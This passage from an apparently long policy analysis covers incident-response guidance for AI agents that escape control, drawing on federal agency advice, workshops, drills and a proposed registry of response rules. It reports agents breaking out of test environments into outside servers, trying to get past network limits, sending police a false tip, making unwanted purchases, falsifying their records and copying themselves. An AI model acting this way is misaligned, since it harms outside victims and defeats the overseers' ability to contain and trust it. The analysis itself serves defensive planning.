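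Some cases involving several agents are harder to classify. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the July attack, and an agent that breaks into a server because another agent asked it to has, in a sense, been instructed. The other agent is neither the operator nor obviously an attacker. Since the definition covers groups of agents, it is sensible to read it as meaning that the whole group acted without instructions, but the agencies could have made this explicit.

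It is also debatable whether the false homicide tip sent by Anthropic's model fits the definition. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on live web pages and carry them out, so the company could argue that the model did as instructed. But any such instruction probably implies that the model should not send the police false information. The visa applications fit the definition more easily, because the model was supposed to use a practice form and submitted the real one instead.

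In a press release four days after publication, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording would cover the hidden-text purchase, because the company never intended to buy anything, but it might not cover an agent that escaped its test environment and reached only an internal server. Companies would do better to use the guide's definition, which covers the internal escape, giving them a chance to act before an agent harms anyone outside the company.

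An event counts as a near miss if it presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agent's $4,000 purchase would probably have been a near miss if the card company had declined it. An OpenAI agent's failed attempt on May 8 to get past its network limits would probably count too, and California's law wouldn't have required anyone to report it.

### Preparing for an incident

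The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and the organization |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before restarting |
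| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

Most of the technical advice is familiar from ordinary computer security. The agencies advise companies to give an agent access only to what its task requires, tell it clearly where the task ends, and restrict its contact with the internet and with other agents. The advice rests on a less familiar assumption, that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a company's defenses. A company that accepts this can't treat an escape as a remote possibility, so it needs a plan for one before testing starts.

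The agencies recommend such a plan, which they call a "control policy". It lists defined scenarios with the intended response to each, and the company builds software to carry out those responses automatically. The worked plan for the invented company's agent could serve as a first draft. One entry might require the system to end the session within a minute if the agent tries a password nobody gave it.

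Automatic enforcement would have helped on July 19, when OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents after an alert. But a list of scenarios can't cover everything. The invented company might have planned for stolen passwords and strange payments, but not for its agent phoning customers. A default rule would help, for example that any agent that crosses a boundary in an unlisted way stays paused until a person has reviewed the case.

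Companies should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly after a near miss, not just an incident. For a test with no customers, this takes little more than the researchers' time.

Staff need criteria and severity scores to decide which events justify a stop. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that the run could continue. A written scale could have settled this in advance by giving a high score to any agent that probes the company's own network, whatever its task. Companies would also score near misses, which should make it harder to dismiss a failed escape as an interesting research result.

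The agencies want drills to cover detection, recovery and reporting as well as the response. A drill that ends when the agent stops wouldn't reveal that nobody has the supplier's phone number, or that the only person who can approve a restart can't be reached.

Companies should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This would help a supplier that sees the agent's name in its logs and wants someone to switch it off. It would have been of little use to Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents had attacked it. A victim in that position would have to contact every major developer, and each developer would need to check its own systems when the victim asked.

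Finally, the agencies recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits and research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should hire established security firms. After an incident like the one in July, a company would probably want both, because security firms have more experience tracing break-ins and preserving evidence, while METR and Redwood know more about why an agent might falsify its own records.

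### Detecting, stopping and restarting

The detection practices also account for failures of the monitors themselves. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is far too much data for people to read. It is therefore important to test the monitors and keep agents away from them. The invented company could test its monitors by planting a fake escape in the logs once a week and timing how long the alert takes to reach someone.

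Johnson reads the guide as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The passage he quotes is narrower. It recommends that both people and AI systems take part in red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own defenses to find weaknesses. The warning is still sensible, because two models with similar training may share a blind spot, and an AI monitor could miss the same thing every time.

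When a monitor raises an alarm, staff should preserve evidence and stop the activity, but these can conflict. The agencies suggest running agents on machines that a company uses once and then discards, which leaves an agent fewer places to hide something for later. But deleting the machine could delete the record of what the agent did. The invented company should therefore send its logs to separate storage while the agent is running, so that staff can stop the agent immediately without losing the logs.

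Johnson also describes "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline. Under the guide, senior executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This is good advice for restarts but riskier for an emergency stop, because at 3:10 on Sunday morning the duty lead may spend half an hour trying to reach an executive while the agent copies more files. To avoid that delay, software or the duty lead could make the first stop, and executives could then decide how long the project stays paused.

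The seventh practice addresses the mistake OpenAI made on July 7, when it restarted its tests after repairing only the flaws it knew about. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. To follow this practice, the invented company would try to break out of the repaired environment by other routes, then add a second barrier in case the repair fails.

### Telling victims, officials and the public

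The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. "Coordinate" suggests more than sending a notice. In its email about the Medicare site, OpenAI told Services Australia what had happened, but coordination would also have let the agency ask questions and get help within hours.

The table below shows how the invented company could carry out these practices after its agent downloaded a supplier's customer list early on Sunday. The contents and times are illustrative, not the agencies' own.

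| Who hears | What the first message contains | When |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Which system the agent entered and when, which password it used, what it copied, and the number of an engineer who can answer questions | Sunday morning, by phone and email |
| Government | The same facts, plus whether the agent has stopped and whether other organizations may be affected | By Monday morning, with the cause to follow |
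| The public | What happened and what the company has changed, without details that would help someone repeat it | As soon as the supplier has closed the hole, and within two weeks in any case |

The supplier comes first because it can change the password. An early public announcement could attract other intruders to the same weakness, but waiting indefinitely would let the company keep the incident quiet, so the last row limits the delay. The messages in the first two rows can go out before anyone knows why the agent did it.

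The company would still have to meet legal deadlines if it followed this schedule. Once New York's law takes effect, its 72-hour deadline would apply if the incident met the law's definition.

The federal government's main reporting system is designed for victims of cyberattacks. In November, CISA added more detail about attackers' techniques to its incident form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The form is better suited to reporting a stolen customer list than an AI agent's unwanted purchase of a server. A rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks was still waiting for White House review. Even after it takes effect, a hospital might have to report a break-in caused by an AI agent while the agent's developer does not.

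### Whether victims need their own guidance

In December 2026, Parnes criticized the guide in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response to businesses and would gain customers if potential victims decided they were unprepared. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the criticism carefully, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

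The criticism is fair in one important respect, because the agencies wrote for developers. How much the practices help a victim therefore depends on whether the developer notices the incident and chooses to tell them. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, this took weeks or months. Services Australia could have used advice written for victims on how to recognize an AI agent in its logs, which records to keep and how to find out who was running the agent.

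Victims also have some help from an alert CISA published on November 30 about tools that let attackers direct AI agents, and from the FBI's own six-step program for defenders, which it promoted the next day. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA found these tools let attackers work faster and against more organizations at once, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit.

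The alert covers attacks that people direct, not control incidents. But a company under attack usually can't tell which it is facing, and the same precautions help against both. The company should fix known flaws quickly and be able to cut off an intruder at night, because an AI agent can attack at any hour.

The victim of a control incident also needs a quick way to find the developer. The agencies could run a single contact point to forward a victim's evidence to every frontier developer and ask each one to check its logs within a day. If Hugging Face had been able to send such a request on July 16, OpenAI might have identified its agents before July 20. The answer would still depend on the developers' honesty and the quality of their logs.

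### What voluntary guidance can achieve

The practices apply from the start of training, so they cover even a model that nobody intends to sell. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes them as especially relevant to models before deployment and to those with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's internal model fitted both descriptions in July, and duties tied to release would not have covered it.

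The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also addresses this period in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the American guide. The paper warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to help the industry develop good practices that could later become formal standards. Like the US agencies, it isn't trying to impose requirements.

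The seventh practice would have a company check its containment before resuming after an incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further by arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would have to justify continuing even if nothing had gone wrong. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, although OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

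The agencies can revise voluntary advice without waiting for Congress, which helps because they expect new technical methods to keep changing the details. Engineers can also try the practices on real systems before a legislature makes any of them compulsory. But a company can ignore advice it finds inconvenient, and the most inconvenient parts are likely to be the most important, such as telling victims about break-ins they haven't noticed.

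Large developers could still make the practices enforceable against themselves by promising to follow them in the safety frameworks they publish under California law. If the invented company made that promise and then restarted its agent without checking containment, the attorney general could sue. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to leave the promise out.

Courts could also give the guide some weight. A supplier suing over a stolen customer list might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer does, and the company would have to explain why it had no way to stop the agent. The argument would be weaker for incidents before October 2026, although many of the guide's basic security measures are much older.

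The NSA encourages all organizations that use SI to adopt the practices, and singles out people who protect national security systems and defense contractors' networks. Parts of the guide make little sense for a business that only uses another company's agent. Such a business can limit the agent's access, practice switching it off and keep its own logs, but it can't stop copies of the model leaking from the developer's servers.

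### What the agencies left for later

The agencies list severity scores for incidents as an area for future work. For now, each company has to write its own scale. This could weaken the rest of the guide, because the agencies say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. One company might score the stolen customer list two out of ten and conclude that it needn't tell the public, while a competitor might score the same incident seven.

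A common severity scale will be difficult to write. The agencies say severity can depend on both what the agent did and how much effect it had, and an incident can rate high on one and low on the other. Suppose one agent secretly copies itself to another internal server, and staff delete the copy two minutes later. Another agent misunderstands the limits of a cleanup job and erases 3,000 customer files. The second incident did far more damage, but the first may be a much more serious warning about what the model will do next. Separate scores for harm and loss of control would preserve that difference.

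The agencies also plan further work on red-teaming for critical systems. They recommend using AI systems to attack a company's defenses only where an agent that went beyond its task couldn't harm critical systems. This precaution is sensible because the attacking agent might escape too, but it rules out some of the most realistic tests in places like power stations and hospitals. Engineers could instead test a copy of a hospital's network after confirming that the copy is disconnected.

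## Plans drafted and rehearsed jointly

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but a developer can't write those parties' plans for them. Suppose a payroll firm uses the invented company's agent. The agent's software runs on machines the firm rents from a cloud provider, and its model runs on the developer's servers. If the agent breaks into a supplier's system, five organizations each control part of the response.

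| Organization | What it can do | What it needs from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the model and read the agent's written reasoning | The supplier's logs, to see what the agent took |
| Cloud provider | Cut off the rented machines | Someone to say which machines run the agent |
| Payroll firm | Cancel the agent's passwords and pay staff another way | A warning before the agent stops |
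| Supplier | Close the hole and save its logs | The name of whoever runs the agent |
| Government agency | Warn other possible victims and call other governments | The facts, from the other four |

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organizations still plan separately because the one that prepares bears the cost, while the benefit is spread across everyone else. A cloud provider that keeps an engineer on call for other companies' runaway agents pays the whole salary, though most of the people it protects will never be its customers.

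### NIST's workshop

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on May 14, 2026. Raunak and Cihon explained in the opening session that the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on response standards and on better "fly-away kits", the equipment that emergency teams take to an incident.

The morning talks covered attacks on AI systems and then harm from misuse and malfunction. After lunch, speakers presented existing guides, including one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's agenda, an hour-long panel discussed roles and responsibilities for AI agents, and participants then split into four groups for another hour. Two groups discussed attacks and two discussed misuse and malfunction.

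Several speakers described problems that no single company could solve. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity named four in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. Warning signs may appear only in a model's reasoning. Isolating part of a network may not stop an agent, so containing it means restricting its permissions. Recovery has to produce both repaired software and evidence for the people overseeing the system. Investigators can't reconstruct what happened unless someone arranged beforehand to save the exact conditions. In the payroll case, the developer has the model's reasoning, the payroll firm granted the permissions, and the cloud provider may have the only record of the machines.

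Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services pointed out that it can be hard to choose how to contain an agent when other systems depend on it. Suppose the cloud provider stops a payroll agent after it has paid 600 of 1,000 employees. Restarting the job could pay those 600 twice, and only the payroll firm knows how to finish it safely.

The speakers didn't all want the same remedy. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute said that records of AI incidents rely too much on second-hand accounts, and recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum again warned about rules that discourage voluntary sharing. According to slides from the AI Incident Database, product liability is one reason that data on failures is politically hard to collect, and governments have their own interest in collecting it because they use a lot of AI. A government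 could therefore start by collecting data on failures in its own agencies, without waiting for companies to agree.

### Who answers for an agent

Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face was listed as a panelist on roles and responsibilities. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and nobody at the company knew whom to call.

The workshop doesn't appear to have settled the question. NIST's report on it, IR 8621, covers gaps in preparation and response as well as the roles of the organizations involved. In a November summary, NIST still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. Other future work includes monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing, and new resources to help model developers prepare.

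Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers. Roughly, the provider protects the underlying machines and the customer protects what it runs on them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, includes a section on provider and consumer responsibilities in its incident response framework. An agent makes the division harder. The payroll firm gave the agent access to email, but the developer trained the model that used a password it found there.

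Existing law may not settle the matter either. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new federal law. The Act, the main US law against hacking, targets people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. When nobody told an AI agent to break in, it is hard to say whose intention counts. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps in liability especially serious for model developers.

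The five organizations need a contingency plan before any court decides who is liable. They could agree now that the cloud provider cuts the connection first, and decide later who pays. They should put in writing that acting first isn't an admission of fault, because otherwise each organization's lawyers will prefer that another goes first.

NIST's next step is to revise its general incident guide, which it last updated in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Raunak and Cihon also proposed separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction, which will probably be harder to write. In an ordinary break-in, the victim owns the compromised system and can switch it off, but the supplier in the payroll case has no control over the agent.

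### The exercises of 2024

CISA held a joint rehearsal in June 2024, two years before the workshop. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through an invented cyberattack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response without touching real systems. CISA listed Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants.

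FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that one aim of Clayton Romans was to give newer AI companies and established ones a common vocabulary. Romans helped run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies. Participants also concluded that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from the typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA published the scenario, and WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* pointed water utilities to it.

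CISA used lessons from the first exercise to draft a playbook. In the second, it tested the draft on AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes. About 150 specialists helped shape the playbook, according to CISA. The final version, released in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security with the agency and its partners (CISA, 2025).

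CISA also broadened its definition of an incident. The first exercise covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt an AI system's behavior and require intervention. The playbook's later definition, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, has no such condition. Secretly copying a model's weights leaves the model working normally, so the theft fits the playbook's definition but would have fallen outside the first. NIST adopted the playbook's wording as its working definition for attacks on AI.

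But in both definitions, the AI system is the target of the attack. They would not cover the payroll agent's break-in, because the supplier's system is neither part of the agent nor run by it. A rehearsal for the incidents of 2026 would need a different starting point, perhaps a phone call from a supplier who has found a login they can't identify.

Such a rehearsal would also need people from several organizations, each with only the information they would really have. In a drill inside one company, like the one the Chinese developer Z.ai reported, a colleague plays the supplier and already knows which developer to call. The most useful result of a joint exercise might be how many minutes pass between the first alarm and the supplier learning which password to change.

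### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some safety information under an agreement of March 2025. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for this information, including improving incident response plans by working out countermeasures to particular threats in advance. For example, if one member finds a hidden instruction that makes AI agents hand over their passwords, the others can add a response to their plans before anyone uses that instruction against them.

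The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at its member companies. That is plausible, but outsiders would need examples to judge how large the improvements were. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments.

The arrangement's narrow scope makes companies more willing to take part but limits its usefulness in an emergency. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, and a company like Hugging Face would not have received a warning sent only to members. If OpenAI had told the other five in May that its agents were finding ways onto the internet, they could have checked their own tests. The agreement allows OpenAI to share such a warning but doesn't require it, and staff first have to recognize that they have something worth sharing.

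A company can also know about a threat without knowing what the others will do about it. Two members might both know that a stolen model can copy itself to rented machines, yet each might assume the other's cloud business will cut it off.

### Exchanging "if-then" rules

Under Mengesha's proposal of March 2026, developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would tell each other in advance what they intend to do in particular emergencies. Mengesha wants organizations to disclose how they would reason from a warning to an action, as well as the thresholds that safety frameworks already contain, so that others can predict what happens next.

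The exchange would take place through a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios.
2. Each organization files its rules for each scenario, including what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. The registry compares the filings and points out gaps and overlaps.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and corrected rules.

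Other fields already have parts of this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for classifying accidents. Those arrangements developed over decades. Mengesha argues that arrangements for AI can't take that long, and that AI incidents are harder to classify because a failure in one area can spread to another.

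The evidence that an exchange would help is mostly indirect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold for disaster. Companies could learn from a registry what others plan to do, but not where the danger begins. A simpler argument for a registry holds even when everyone is already willing to cooperate.

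### Two plans that wait for each other

Suppose someone has stolen the invented company's model, and copies of it are running on 40 machines rented from a cloud provider. The company and the provider each have a rule for this.

| | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The provider confirms that the files on an account are a copy of our model | Declare an emergency and ask the provider to shut the account down |
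| Cloud provider | The developer confirms that the files on an account are a stolen copy of its model | Inspect the account and shut it down |

Both rules are reasonable. The developer doesn't want to cut off a legitimate business by mistake, and the provider has promised its customers not to look through their files on suspicion alone. At 2:00 on Sunday morning, the provider's monitor flags odd traffic from the account, and its duty engineer asks the developer whether the model is theirs. The developer asks to see the files, but the provider can't open them until the developer confirms the theft. If the number of copies doubles every two hours, there are 320 by 8:00.

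Each company could rehearse its own plan every month without finding this fault, because the colleague playing the other company would give the confirmation when the plan called for it.

In an exchange, a reviewer would list the fact that triggers each rule and the organization that has to supply it. The developer's and provider's rules each depend on the other organization to supply that fact, so neither can start. The reviewer could see this without knowing anything about AI, and simple software could check hundreds of filings for the same kind of loop.

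To break the loop, one company has to act on weaker evidence, and it should choose a step that is easy to undo. The developer could give the provider a fingerprint of the model in advance, a short code calculated from the model's files. If the provider's contracts allow the scan, its software could then look for a match without anyone reading the customer's data. After a match, or a good-faith warning from the developer, the provider would block the account's outgoing traffic for an hour, and the developer would have 30 minutes to confirm the theft. If the software found a match at 2:05, the provider could close the account by 2:35, while there are still roughly 40 copies.

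The new rules also have drawbacks. A thief who alters the files slightly can defeat the fingerprint, so the developer's warning must also count. A mistaken block takes an innocent customer offline for an hour. If that customer is a hospital whose own plan allows 45 minutes to switch to paper bookings, the provider needs to know this before it adopts a five-minute block. It would learn of the conflict from the hospital's filing.

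Exchanging plans on paper doesn't test whether the duty engineer will answer the phone. Mengesha lists regular tabletop exercises among the minimum requirements for a useful registry, along with a set of scenarios, organizations willing to file and someone to review the filings.

### Making the filings honest

Companies have reason to resist publishing rules for themselves, because a published rule limits what managers can do later and vagueness is useful in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Mengesha acknowledges that some organizations might file impressive plans they have no staff to carry out, and that others might treat a filed plan as all the preparation they need.

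The proposed incentives for organizations with good plans include lighter regulation, access to public computing power and eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. The bond is the better idea, because keeping it depends on what the company does in the emergency. Lighter regulation would reward a company for a well-written plan and relax oversight before anyone had seen the plan work.

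Mengesha doesn't think a global registry is realistic while governments mistrust each other, and suggests starting with one country, a pair of allies or a group of companies. The Forum would be a practical place for a trial, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models and also run large cloud services. Its current agreement covers threats and weaknesses, though, so the members might have to extend it to their response rules.

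### Who is in the room

Joint drafting gives companies a chance to shape the rules they will later be held to. The same concern arose over developers' separate meetings with the chairs of the EU Code. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, looked for signs of such influence in comments to NIST on AI agent security. Only ACT, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the danger that guidance designed around the largest companies would shut out small ones. The institute takes that danger seriously but sees little sign of capture so far, because the comments came from many kinds of business, including model developers, cloud platforms and sellers of monitoring tools.

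That variety makes it harder for one company to impose its own design, but it offers less protection against a deal that suits all the companies. For example, developers and cloud providers could easily agree that the customer is responsible for switching off a misbehaving agent, and the payroll firm would learn this only on the night of the incident. Mengesha's rotating panel might help, although officials can also distort the scenarios to expand their own agency's powers.

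Secrecy is harder to avoid. If a cloud provider's rule is to investigate any account whose traffic triples, an attacker who reads the rule will keep traffic below that level. Mengesha would publish the scenarios but share the responses only with the organizations involved. But a hospital needs to know some of a provider's response to write its own plan. The registry could tell the hospital whom to call and how much warning to expect, and keep the exact triggers confidential.

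Antitrust law constrains the developers, because an agreement among rivals to withhold products can hurt customers even if safety is the stated reason. Competitors can also learn when a model is due from a rule such as "if our next model passes this test in March, we will delay its release by 60 days." Filing separately with a public authority is safer than negotiating in private, and the filings can leave out prices and release dates. A rule about cutting off a stolen copy reveals almost nothing of commercial value.

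The people most likely to be harmed are also the hardest to include. NIST invited developers, service providers, incident responders, infrastructure operators, academics, security professionals and officials to its workshop. CISA planned its second exercise for AI companies and infrastructure operators that were already adopting AI. The supplier in the payroll case does not clearly belong to either group, since it may never have bought an AI product. It has no reason to attend a meeting about agents until one breaks into its systems. This is partly why Parnes could complain in December that the official advice neglected victims.

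Organizers could start by inviting victims of the 2026 AI incidents. Hugging Face could describe tracing an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible, and the Philadelphia police could explain how a false homicide tip affects their work.
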